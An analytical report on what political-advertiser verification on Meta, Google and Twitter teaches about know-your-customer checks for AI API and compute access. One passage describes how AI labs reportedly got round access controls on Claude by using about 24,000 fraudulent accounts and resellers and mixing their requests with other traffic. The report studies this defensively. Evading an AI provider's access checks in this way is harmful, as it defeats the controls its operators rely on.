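# Lessons from verifying political advertisers for know-your-customer rules on AI access

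## What advertiser verification and AI customer checks are meant to do

Advertiser verification means that an online platform checks the identity of anyone who wants to buy a political ad. Facebook introduced it in the United States in 2018, and other large platforms adopted their own versions. The aim was to make covert influence harder, meaning attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Companies that run the most capable AI models, and companies that rent out the chips those models need, have since begun to check some of their customers too, and governments have begun to write rules about whom these companies may serve. Both practices borrow from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Platforms have been checking political advertisers for longer than AI companies have been checking customers, and they have done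 so against opponents who were trying to get past the checks.

### The 2016 ads

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with catering contracts from the Russian government, funded it. The agency bought 3,393 Facebook and Instagram ads over two years for about $100,000, according to the 2019 volume of the US Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into Russian interference. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million people in the United States saw at least one of them. About a quarter of the ads reached nobody, and 56% of the views came after the November 2016 election.

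The ads were a small part of the operation. The agency also produced more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, and by Facebook's estimate as many as 126 million Americans came across material from its Facebook pages. The committee put the agency's running costs at around $1.25 million a month, so two years of ads cost less than a tenth of one month's spending. That budget also covered work aimed at Russians and at other countries, but the ads were still a small part of the American share. Even so, the ads exposed the agency, because Facebook found them first and the accounts behind them led its investigators to the free posts.

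Few of the ads looked like election advertising. Of the 1,519 that people saw before the vote, 77 named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, so a rule that covered only ads naming a presidential candidate would have missed about 95% of them. Most of the others dealt with race, immigration, gun rights and similar subjects. Some invited users to follow a page, after which the agency could reach those users without paying.

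Almost all the ads were paid for in roubles, according to the committee's analysis, and that is easy to spot. The indictment of February 2018, Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), describes deception that is harder to detect. It names thirteen people, twelve of whom had worked for the agency, according to the Department of Justice. The grand jury alleged that they often registered their Russian bank accounts and credit cards in the names of Americans they had invented. From 2016 they also used real Americans' social security numbers, home addresses and birth dates, without their knowledge, to open accounts at a US bank and at the payment company PayPal. PayPal used bank account numbers to verify its users, so the agency bought such numbers from online sellers; the indictment lists fourteen. The agency also acquired fake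 driving licences, some in the victims' names. It then used some of the PayPal accounts to pay for Facebook ads.

American Banker's *Mueller indictment says Russians used PayPal to buy Facebook ads* pointed out that members of Congress had criticised Facebook for not growing suspicious of rouble payments, but that an ad bought with a stolen American identity and a PayPal account was unlikely to raise suspicion. Most of the ads carried an obvious sign of foreign origin that nobody acted on, and some came with American identity papers, though the indictment does not give a number. An identity check would probably have stopped a buyer who had only a rouble card, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped one with a real person's social security number and a forged licence. The grand jury alleged that the agency was already seeking false documents "to use as proof of identity" when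 buying ads, at a time when Facebook had no special check for political advertisers.

### What the platforms adopted

In *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent*, Facebook vice presidents Goldman and Himel (2018) announced that advertisers would have to confirm their identity and location before running any ad about an election or a contested national issue. Each ad would carry a "paid for by" line, and a public, searchable archive would keep its image and text, the amount spent and some information about the audience. The system went live in the United States in May 2018, and, according to Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), the archive would keep ads for up to seven years. A month later, Twitter opened an ads transparency centre and began to mark US federal campaign ads with a badge and a disclaimer, according to AFP's *Facebook boosts ad transparency as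 it braces for elections* (2018).

The identity check ties an account to a person in a known place, which makes it harder for someone in St Petersburg to buy ads while posing as a Texan. The label informs people who see the ad. The archive makes the ad visible to people outside the targeted audience, who would otherwise never see it and so could not object to it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency aimed dozens of ads at Michigan and Wisconsin, most of them about police brutality. A journalist in New York would have had no ordinary way to find them.

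Extending the rule to issue ads mattered a lot because Facebook's October 2017 rule covered only electoral ads. By the committee's figures, that earlier rule would not have applied to most of the agency's ads.

The system relied heavily on what advertisers disclosed. Facebook's *Marketing API, Ads with Political Content* (2018), a notice to software developers, told advertisers to indicate when an ad had political content and to name its funding source. Facebook checked the person running the account, but the name in the "paid for by" line began as that person's own statement. An advertiser who did not declare an ad's political content might avoid the process altogether. This report calls such an ad an undeclared political ad. Goldman and Himel said that Facebook was adding staff and software to find these ads but would not catch all of them, and they asked users to report any they saw.

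### Know-your-customer rules in banking

Banks have worked on the same problem for longer, and their rules require more than checking someone's passport. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes the US rules. The duties fall into three steps.

1. Identify the customer, and verify that identity.
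2. If the customer is a company, find its beneficial owners, the people who in the end own or control it. The US rule asks for every individual who owns 25% or more, plus an individual who controls the company.
3. Learn what the account is for, then monitor it, report suspicious transactions and update the customer's details as the risk requires.

If a company has five equal owners, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, so the bank learns only the name of the person in control. The last step depends on knowing what the account is for, because the bank can't judge a two-million-dollar transfer without knowing, for example, that the account belongs to a bakery.

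In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens a new account. Banks must still identify them when the company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it. The duty to monitor did not change.

Prigozhin's arrangements show why a bank asks who owns a company. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia alleged that his company Concord recorded its payments to the agency as software support and sent the money through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliated companies. The card that finally paid for a Facebook ad might be in the name of an American who did not exist. A proper identity check would have revealed that the person was fake, but it would not have led anyone to Concord. Facebook's 2018 system checked identity, took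 the advertiser's word for who was paying, and left a fair amount of the monitoring to people who chose to search the archive.

### APIs and rented compute

Most people use AI models through a chat page, but businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. The customer opens an account, provides a means of payment and gets a key, a long secret string sent with every request so that the developer knows whom to bill. If a firm builds a homework helper this way and ten thousand pupils use it, the developer can scan what the pupils ask, but it has only one customer and one key, and cannot tell from the key who typed each request.

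Compute is the processing power of AI chips. A company can buy the chips or rent time on them from a data centre, which may be on another continent. Customers who rent log in over the internet and run their own software, including any AI model. The data centre's operator knows the customer's account details, the bill and how heavily the machines are used. It usually knows much less about the purpose of the work than an AI developer does, because the developer receives every request in readable form.

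AI developers have commercial as well as safety reasons to want to know who their customers are. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. The laboratories were using the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories went through services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which need not look unusual for a business. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and supports export controls,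 and its attributions rest largely on its own data.

Governments worry about resale for a different reason, its role in cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to the spread of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run an open model's files, so its developer has no account to check, and identity checks on an API don't prevent attackers from using it.

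The main concern with rented compute is export control. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a chip in a third country can serve a Chinese customer remotely. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, issued a rule in November 2026 to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. This test is similar to the bank's question about beneficial owners, but it depends on where the parent company is headquartered rather than who holds a 25% stake.

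### Four questions

Four questions apply to an ad account, an API key and a rented chip alike.

Identity verification is meant to establish who holds an account, usually by checking a document, an address or a selfie. Theft and forgery are the obvious ways to defeat it. The agency used the identity of one American victim, named in the indictment only as T.W., for a bank account, a PayPal account and emails to political activists in Florida.

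A verified account holder may be acting for someone else. The party that pays for and directs an ad or an account is its sponsor, and the sponsor's name need not appear anywhere. A front is a real or apparently real person or organisation that passes the checks in its own name while acting for a hidden sponsor. The Internet Research Agency kept a list of more than 100 real Americans whom it had contacted through false personas, and it paid some Americans for work at rallies. If it had instead sent one of them money to buy an ad, every document used for verification would have been genuine. A reseller, an intermediary that buys access under its own verified account and passes it on to others, raises the same difficulty, though many resellers are honest businesses.

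A company must decide which customers to check, because checks cost money and annoy people. AFP reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told reporters in June 2018 that politicians had complained and that "more manual reviews and checks mean more delays". Facebook decided which advertisers to check by the subject of their ads, so somebody had to judge what each ad was about. An AI developer cannot do the same when a customer signs up, because the customer has not yet asked the model for anything.

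After approval, a political ad has to appear in front of people to work, and an archive can show it to everyone else. A request to an AI model passes between the customer and the developer, so the public has no chance to notice it. In one of the three campaigns, Anthropic noticed that supposedly separate accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, which suggested they were working together. It then used metadata from the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the laboratory. Request timing and metadata exist only once an account is in use. In September 2017, ten months after the election, Facebook announced that it had discovered the Russian ads.

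## What an advertiser identity check proves

An American who wants to run political ads on Facebook or Instagram has to give Meta a government ID, a domestic address and a name for the "paid for by" label. Meta has far better evidence that the ID is genuine than that the name on the label is accurate, and most people see only that name.

### ID, address and label

The ID check covers the individual who handles the ad. In 2018 an applicant uploaded a picture of a driving licence and gave the last four digits of a social security number. By September 2025 Meta was asking anyone who created, edited, published or paused a political ad for a government ID from the country where the ad would run. *Your Checklist to Run Political Ads on Meta*, from the campaign agency Speakeasy Political, also lists proof of a physical address and a notarised statement, and warns clients that the process can take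 two to three weeks.

A match between face, name and document shows that a person of that name exists, and that the applicant either is that person or has obtained the papers. It does not show Meta who employs the applicant or where the money comes from. The check also applies only to the moment it is made, so a stranger who later hijacks the page gets its approval too.

Facebook confirmed an applicant's address by mailing a letter containing a code, which the applicant had to enter online, according to The Campaign Workshop's guide for campaigns, *Facebook Political Ads Policy 2020* (2019). This is better evidence than a typed address because somebody in the United States has to open the letter, though that person may be a front for someone else. Meta's more recent instructions require a residential address only "in certain cases", so the check relies more on the ID.

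Facebook required advertisers to type an accurate name for the label. But Rob Leathern, then a director of product management at Facebook, told ProPublica in 2018 that there was no reliable list of every name an organisation might legitimately use. Facebook mainly looked for profanity, the names of hate groups, web addresses, and vague or inaccurate descriptions.

### Typed names and confirmed names

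On 30 September 2018, Twitter began checking payers' names against their Employer Identification Numbers, which the US tax authority gives to organisations. ProPublica found a campaign called Energy In Depth advertising on both Twitter and Facebook. Its Twitter ads named the payer as the Independent Petroleum Association of America, the trade association that runs the campaign, but its Facebook ads did not. The campaign said that it complied with Facebook's rules and disclosed the connection on its website, and Facebook agreed that the ads were within its policy. ProPublica found 12 campaigns on Facebook whose payer names belonged to no legal entity, and together they had spent more than $800,000.

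The name an advertiser types in shows only what it wants to be called. If the name has been confirmed, a reader can use it to look up a company record or a list of officers. The organisation may still be a front, because an Employer Identification Number (EIN) shows that an organisation exists but doesn't show who funds it.

The ID number an advertiser supplies also has to match its name. Just before the November 2018 midterm elections, a page called America Progress Now was urging left-wing voters to support Green Party candidates in close races. Facebook said the group had supplied either an EIN or a Federal Election Commission (FEC) number. ProPublica found no group of that name in the FEC's register or in the company databases it searched, and nobody at the group's listed address in the Bronx had heard of it. Facebook may well have known who was behind the page, but readers had no way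 to find out.

### The hundred senators

In the same weeks, VICE News (2018) tested whether Facebook checked the payer names that advertisers typed in. Its reporters first got Facebook to approve labels naming Vice President Mike Pence, the Democratic Party chairman Tom Perez and the Islamic State group as payers, although Facebook refused one for Hillary Clinton. They then applied in the names of all 100 sitting US senators, and Facebook approved every one, typically within a few minutes. For these applications they used ten fake pages with no content, some under names such as "Ninja Turtles PAC", and changed the payer's name after each approval. The only name Facebook refused in this round was Mark Zuckerberg's.

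The reporters obtained permission to use the labels but bought no ads, so the test leaves open whether Facebook would have caught an ad that ran under one of them. The test also did not defeat the ID check. Facebook required a licence and part of a social security number along with the payer's name, so it presumably knew which journalist was posing as Mitch McConnell. But it failed to verify the link between the person it had identified and the name it was about to show the public.

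Facebook conceded that it should not have approved any of the 100 labels. It argued that the labels had still made political advertising more transparent, and that they were only one part of a system in which outsiders could use the ad archive to hold advertisers to account.

Ten months later, Harbath and Schiff (2019) acknowledged in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US* that some advertisers had tried to use misleading labels. They announced that Facebook would ask advertisers for more evidence and let them choose among five options.

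| Evidence the advertiser supplies | Name on the label | Mark shown to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIN | Registered organisation | "Confirmed Organization" |
| Government website and matching .gov or .mil email | Registered organisation | "Confirmed Organization" |
| FEC number | Registered organisation | "Confirmed Organization" |
| Phone number, business email, deliverable address and matching website | Organisation name the advertiser submits | "About this ad" |
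| Nothing beyond the page administrator's own ID | Administrator's legal name | "About this ad" |

Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook said it would check the details of confirmed organisations against government records. After complaints about the process, Facebook moved the deadline from mid-October to 7 November 2019. The two weaker options were for small businesses and local politicians who might lack a federal number. They were probably necessary, but the fourth option let an organisation with a website and a postal address choose its own name without appearing in any government register.

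The new rules would have made the VICE test much harder to repeat. But ProPublica reported in October 2024 that Meta had since relaxed them, allowing advertisers to give the name of their Facebook page as the payer. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found more than 100,000 ads whose labels did not accurately name whoever was responsible. Many of the labels named entities that did not exist. Meta replied that it has rules to prevent the abuse of page names. Its current policy, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, still requires a "verified" label, but given the 2024 findings I would not take "verified" to mean that Meta has found the payer in a public register.

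### Google's version

For most ad formats, Google generates the label from the verified record. Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification* describes a process of up to two steps, each taking up to five business days. An agency that buys ads for a client, such as a party, must verify as the client rather than as itself. Verification expires periodically, and Google revokes it after finding that an advertiser gave false information.

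Organisations need an FEC number, a state election ID or an EIN. Since January 2022, Google has required those using an EIN to provide a document showing both the number and the organisation's name, such as a tax authority letter, certificate of incorporation or recent bank statement, according to its *Update to Political content policy (January 2022)* (2022). This guards against a number that doesn't match the name, but not against a front that has its own tax number and bank account.

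Google's stricter rules also apply to fewer ads. Google's *Political content* defines US election ads as those featuring federal, state or territory candidates, officeholders or parties, or state or territory ballot measures. An ad about immigration or policing that features none of these falls under the rules for ordinary ads. Since June 2025, advertisers running ordinary ads have been able to edit the payer's name themselves, and Google's *Ads transparency* makes them responsible for its accuracy, though Google also shows a verified advertiser's legal or trademark name. Most of the Internet Research Agency's ads in 2016 were issue ads, so under today's Google rules they would probably have needed only the ordinary check.

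### Sixty-three scam advertisers

All of this concerns whether the advertiser's name is right. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, looked instead at what some advertisers did after Meta had approved them. Its *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, published in October 2025, identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,600 political ads on Meta's platforms.

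The researchers started from Meta's own lists of political advertisers, ranked by spending. They took four periods ending on 1 July 2025 (one day, seven days, 30 days and 90 days) and examined the first 15 pages of results for each. They classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of these criteria:

- its ads offered government benefits that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as fake;
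- its ads used tactics that the Federal Trade Commission lists as signs of a scam;
- several people had complained to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, that it had scammed them;
- its ads resembled those of a scam network that the researchers and ProPublica had exposed in October 2024;
- Meta had removed its ads for deceptive business practices.

A failure rate for the identity check can't be calculated from the 63 advertisers. Meta had 21,899 political advertisers in the 90-day period, and the researchers looked only at the biggest spenders, so they could not have found the small scammers. The calculation would also require the number of scammers who applied and did not get through, which Meta has not published. The $49 million is the advertisers' lifetime spending. In the 90-day period, at least 45 of them spent more than $18 million in total.

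The advertisers that meet the researchers' definition also vary. One called Relief Eligibility Center used a fabricated video of Donald Trump to promise every American $5,000. End The Wokeness, the largest political advertiser on Meta in the 30 days to 1 July, offered "free" hats to people who then found they were paying for a monthly membership. In response to many complaints, the company behind it said it had refunded or cancelled the charges. Relief Eligibility Center is a much clearer case of fraud than End The Wokeness.

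The most damaging finding for Meta is that 30 of these 63 advertisers were still advertising on 30 September 2025, although it had removed ads from all of them within the previous 12 months. It had disabled 35 accounts, six of them only after they had spent over $1 million each. (30 and 35 add up to more than 63, so the two counts must overlap or cover slightly different things.) Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical copies of an ad for a fictitious Medicare spending card. Meta removed more than three quarters of them but kept accepting new ones. The researchers cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that, according to an internal document, Meta allowed advertisers between eight and 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before banning them.

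Meta seems not to have applied its own check properly to one advertiser, Health Benefits for Seniors, which spent $902,890 in the 90-day period under labels that lacked the business website and postal address Meta requires. Nobody outside Meta can see what ID the 63 advertisers submitted, so some may have used false ID. They would not have needed to, because the ID check does not test whether an advertised stimulus payment is real.

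Meta declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. It told *The New York Times* that it enforced its rules vigorously and would invest in new technical defences, and that scammers "constantly evolve their tactics to try to evade detection". The last point is a weak explanation for 59 copies of the same ad, although it is no doubt true of many scammers.

### Identification and vetting

Meta describes its authorisation process as a way to establish advertisers' "authenticity and legitimacy". An ID is evidence of authenticity, but a swindler with a genuine passport also passes an identity check. Establishing legitimacy requires vetting, which means judging whether the identified person should have access at all. That takes other evidence, such as a licence, a record of complaints or past conduct on the platform.

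Since 2021, Google has required US health insurance advertisers to prove that they are licensed, as well as who they are. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Meta had no such requirement. Google can rely on state regulators, who decide who may sell insurance. Nobody licenses political campaigners, and many people would object if Meta began to decide which of them were honest. For the 63 advertisers, though, Meta could have relied on its own removal records instead of judging their political honesty.

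In December 2026, the European Union called for better advertiser verification at Meta in its preliminary findings on scam ads (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Better document checks alone would catch impostors but miss swindlers who use their own names.

The identity check does hinder the foreign buyers it was meant to stop. When Facebook introduced it in 2018, ProPublica judged that the new rules would make it harder to repeat the exact method the Russians had used in 2016. A buyer in St Petersburg would now need an American document, and usually an American address or a helper who lived at one. A well-funded agency can arrange this, though it costs money and the helper might talk, but someone abroad who wants to spend $50 on a provocative ad will probably give up.

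The check is a small burden for a scammer with a large budget, partly because Meta checks people and the ads run from pages. Senior Health Daily USA created its page on 26 May 2025 and had spent $705,366 on ads by 1 July. A wait of two or three weeks for approval can't have delayed it much, and whoever ran it may already have been approved through an earlier page.

The check also gives Meta a name and a document that it can compare with other accounts or hand to the police. The public gets less information. In 2018 Facebook declined to tell ProPublica who was behind two campaigns that its reporters could not trace. But even an uninformative label can help an investigator. Senior Health Daily USA named its payer as "American Relief Programs", and the Tech Transparency Project found the same name on the labels of two dozen other advertisers.

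## Deciding which advertisers must be checked

Meta checks advertisers' identities only for ads it knows are political, so the check's reach depends on how many undeclared political ads Meta can find.

### Declaration, review and removal

An advertiser declares a political ad while setting it up. Meta reviews other ads before they run, mostly with software and sometimes with human reviewers. If this review finds an undeclared political ad, the ad never runs and the public never learns of it. If the review misses the ad, it runs until the software flags it or a user reports it. Meta then takes it down and keeps a copy in the archive, with a note that it ran without a disclaimer. The archive can't show who paid, because the advertiser never said. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, lists self-reporting, automated review and manual review as still in use.

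### An audit of 33.8 million ads

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), is the most thorough test of this system. Facebook's data feed for researchers returned only ads already known to be political, so the team, mostly at KU Leuven and New York University, wrote software that visited the public archive about once a day and copied every ad then running from each page on their list. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had marked it as political. Between July 2020 and February 2021, they collected 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million other ads from 215,030 advertisers.

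Advertisers declared about 98% of the political ads themselves. Facebook detected the other 72,678 after they had started running. The median detected ad ran for less than two days, but together these ads had at least 2.1 billion views. Facebook probably detected a further 49,263 only after they had finished running, too late to prevent any views.

To estimate how many of the detected ads were political, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 from US advertisers. They applied Facebook's definition rather than their own and met to discuss their disagreements. They judged 166 of the ads (55%) not political and 65 (22%) political, and could not agree on the other 69 (23%). Many of the disputes were about whether an ad on a social issue was meant to "influence public opinion", which is Facebook's test. Others involved incidental references, such as a candidate's yard sign in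 a photograph of a house for sale. A rule for rented compute can use a numerical threshold, which leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

To count the political ads that Facebook missed, the researchers needed ads that were indisputably political. Facebook requires politicians, parties and campaign groups to declare all their ads, so the researchers compiled lists of their pages from election registers, research databases and the categories that pages had chosen for themselves. These pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, of which Facebook detected 6,010 and missed 116,963.

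### Precision and recall

Two standard measures of such a filter are precision, the share of flagged ads that are political, and recall, the share of undeclared political ads that it flags. The audit's worldwide counts are as follows.

| Outcome | Ads |
| --- | --- |
| Detected, and political | 32,487 |
| Detected, but not political | 40,191 |
| Political, but missed | 116,963 |

Precision = 32,487 / (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45

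Recall = 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

More than half of the detections were therefore wrong. Facebook also missed nearly four in five of the undeclared political ads, and these missed ads outnumbered all the ads it detected, whether correctly or not, by 61%. The three counts add up to about 189,000 cases, and Facebook got 83% of them wrong, which is the first figure in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

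That 83% excludes the roughly 29 million ordinary ads that Facebook correctly left alone, as well as the ads it stopped before they ran. The known errors make up about 0.5% of all ads in the sample. Facebook reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March 2020 and election day because the advertiser had not completed authorisation. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes or repeat submissions of the same ad, but recall for the whole system could still be well above 0.22.

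Other choices in the calculation favour Facebook. The precision figure counts the 69 disputed ads as correct detections. Without them, precision in the US sample falls to 0.22. (The worldwide count of wrong detections is extrapolated from that sample.) The recall figure counts detections from all advertisers but misses only from openly political pages. On those pages alone, where the decision should be easiest, Facebook caught 4.9% of undeclared ads.

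The sample has a more serious gap for anyone interested in covert influence. It includes only pages with at least one known political ad, so it leaves out any page that never declared one and was never caught. The Internet Research Agency would have wanted its pages to go undetected in this way. The missed ads in the audit came from openly political pages, so they are of little use for estimating how many hidden sponsors got through.

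### Why the United States looked better

Facebook missed less than 1% of all ads from political pages in the United States but, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy, 45% in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that the software may work poorly in some languages. That is plausible, but Facebook also did poorly in the United States, where by their count it caught 416 of the 11,356 ads that political pages had not declared. That rate, 3.7%, is slightly worse than its worldwide rate. The share of American ads it missed is low mainly because American campaigns declared nearly all their ads.

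The same campaigns behaved differently when declaring an ad as political meant they could not run it. Facebook suspended political advertising in the United States after the November 2020 election. During the suspension, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Facebook missed undeclared ads from several politicians after the vote, including a US senator who had run for president.

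Getting caught had few consequences for advertisers. The 75 pages with the most detected ads all kept advertising. Only 22 of them began to declare more of their ads, and over half of those did so only briefly. Of the pages with at least one detected ad, 3.3% later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study.

### Harmless ads

Of the 166 wrongly detected ads, the largest group (73) promoted ordinary products and services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad inviting people to look at new models. Another 42 concerned COVID-19 or health. Edelson told GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, that Facebook had to exempt government health bodies because it could not separate political ads about COVID from ads telling people where to get a vaccine. The exemption did not cover a community group running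 its own vaccine drive.

Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, tested for the same problem during the 2018 midterm campaign. Their volunteers posted 477 computer-generated ads on Facebook and Google for subjects unrelated to the election, such as government websites and civic events. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2% of the ads it received, including 17.5% of those for government websites. Google prohibited none. The researchers found no evidence of partisan bias.

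The 4.2% error rate is the share of harmless ads that Facebook blocked, while the 55% rate is the share of blocked ads that were harmless. Ordinary ads so outnumber undeclared political ones that a filter can be right about almost all ordinary ads and still produce mostly false alarms. The 40,191 wrong detections in the later audit were about 0.14% of the non-political ads. If Meta made the filter stricter, it would catch more political ads but also take down more ads for car dealers and vaccine drives.

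There is little sign that Meta had solved this by 2024. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) used a dataset covering all Meta ads aimed at EU countries, which avoids the gap in the earlier sample. It estimated that, across 16 countries, Meta acted on 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that more than 60% of the ads Meta did act on fell outside Meta's own definition of a political ad. *No Embargo In Sight* (AI Forensics, 2024) put the share caught at under 5%. The ads that got through included those of a pro-Russian campaign.

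### The European definition

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising became fully effective on 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). A paid message can count as political advertising in either of two ways:

- it comes from a political actor, or from someone acting for one, and is not purely private or purely commercial;
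- it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law or regulation, at any level from the EU to a town council.

Official notices about how and when to vote are exempt. A platform can apply much of the first test by comparing the advertiser with a list of candidates and parties. The second requires judgement, and the regulation lists what to consider, including the ad's content, sponsor, language, timing, audience and objective. A charity's ad in favour of a bill on pesticides would probably meet the second test.

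The regulation still relies on declarations. A platform must ask each sponsor whether its ad is political, and the sponsor is responsible for answering truthfully. The platform must demand a correction if the answer is "manifestly erroneous". In the three months before a vote, a platform may sell ads about that vote only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, residents with the right to vote in it, or EU organisations that nobody outside the Union ultimately owns or controls. Banks also ask who ultimately owns a customer, but here the platform can accept the sponsor's own statement as the answer. Sponsors who break the rules face fines, which a platform cannot impose through its terms of service.

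Google and Meta decided not to sell political ads under these rules. *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, by Google vice president Kroeber-Riel (2024), argued that the definition covered so many issues that Google could not reliably identify the ads at scale, and that there was no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries. Google finished withdrawing on 22 September 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) put more weight on the regulation's targeting limits, which Meta said would leave it with a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users". Meta's ban took effect on 6 October.

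Google's objection that political ads are hard to identify is fair, given how badly Meta's filter had done with a narrower definition. But a ban doesn't remove the difficulty, because the companies still have to recognise political ads to refuse them. It also removes the reason to declare an ad, since declared ads used to run with a label and are now refused. During the American suspension of 2020, some advertisers had already responded by not declaring their ads.

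### Political ads after the bans

The bans sharply cut the volume of political advertising. In December 2025, *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) found that most of Hungary's large political advertisers had no active ads left or had made them much less political, but some carried on. The National Resistance Movement, which the paper describes as a proxy for the government, launched 76 Facebook ads for eight AI-generated videos after 10 October. By 4 December Meta had removed 47 of the ads, ten within an hour and 18 after at least a week. It removed only 21 of the 30 ads for one video, although the 30 differed only in their target audience. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, while one that the group did not advertise had 28,000.

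Meta did worse with ordinary candidates a month later. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 candidates of Fidesz, the ruling party going into the April 2026 election, placed 181 political ads in January. Meta removed 19 of them, and the rest avoided explicit party branding.

Recognising an ad as political did not always stop the advertiser from running it again. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, in *The Enforcement Gap*, followed a Facebook page that ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos in the seven weeks before the Hungarian vote. Meta classified all 121 as political, usually quickly. In 96% of observed cases, the page reposted the same material under a new ad number the day the old ad ended or the day after. Meta judged each ad separately and seems never to have investigated why one page kept producing them. Google did nothing about 15 similar ads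 that the monitors reported.

The broadest count comes from Cyprus, which elected its parliament in May 2026. Carolan (2026) describes in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* how researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory searched the platforms' ad archives for the names of all 753 candidates and their parties. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta, 887 on TikTok (which has banned such ads since 2019) and 15 on Google. Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads on its platform while they were active, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

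The researchers attributed Google's low number to its verifying the account, whereas Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political without checking whether the buyer was a candidate. The comparison is imperfect because a search for names would miss an ad that named nobody, and Google's record in Hungary was poor. Still, a platform that already knows who its advertisers are can compare them with a public list of candidates, which is much easier than interpreting each ad. Four years earlier, Le Pochat and colleagues had recommended closer monitoring of openly political pages. The Cypriot study took two people about a month each. In the 30 hours after the researchers met Meta, the company issued 687 takedown notices, 172 times its previous record for a day, so it could evidently act on the ads once someone pointed them out.

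### What legitimate campaigners lost

Campaigns that obeyed the bans lost a cheap way to reach voters who did not already follow them. Kroeber-Riel conceded that affordable online ads are especially valuable to smaller campaigns. The bans also cover many ads about social issues, so charities lost this option too. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* also counts government bodies among those affected, since their slow and cautious announcements are unlikely to spread unless they pay to promote them.

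The largest advertisers gave up the most spending under the bans. The research programme AlgoSoc found that centrist parties accounted for 70% or more of party spending on Meta in countries such as Germany and Denmark, though it warned that inequalities in television, print and billboards would remain. In Hungary, government-affiliated advertisers had paid for 87% of the political ads on Google and Meta in the nine months before the bans, so the opposition had less advertising to lose. But of the 457 political ads that still ran on Meta's platforms in January and February 2026, after the bans, 456 were linked to the governing party, Fidesz, according to a count reported by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory. Several candidates of the opposition Tisza party had bought no political ads, according to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers.

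## How fronts, resellers and hijacked accounts got through

Hidden sponsors and swindlers have evaded the platforms' checks in four ways: through fronts, agencies that buy ads for clients the platform never deals with directly, accounts stolen or rented from other people, and pages created in bulk and discarded after a few ads. The fronts described below were political. The other three methods were used much more for fraud than for politics, so the amount spent through them is evidence of how well the checks worked but a poor measure of covert influence.

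### Progress 2028

In October 2024, a group called Progress 2028 began running cartoon-style ads on Facebook and Instagram that seemed to support Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. One promised that under her leadership "a nationwide gun buy-back program will take dangerous weapons off our streets". Another described her as fighting to extend Medicare to undocumented immigrants. Harris was proposing neither policy, according to FactCheck.org's *Misleading Digital Campaign Created by Conservative Group Distorts Harris’ Positions* (2024). Both ads drew on positions from her campaign for the 2020 nomination.

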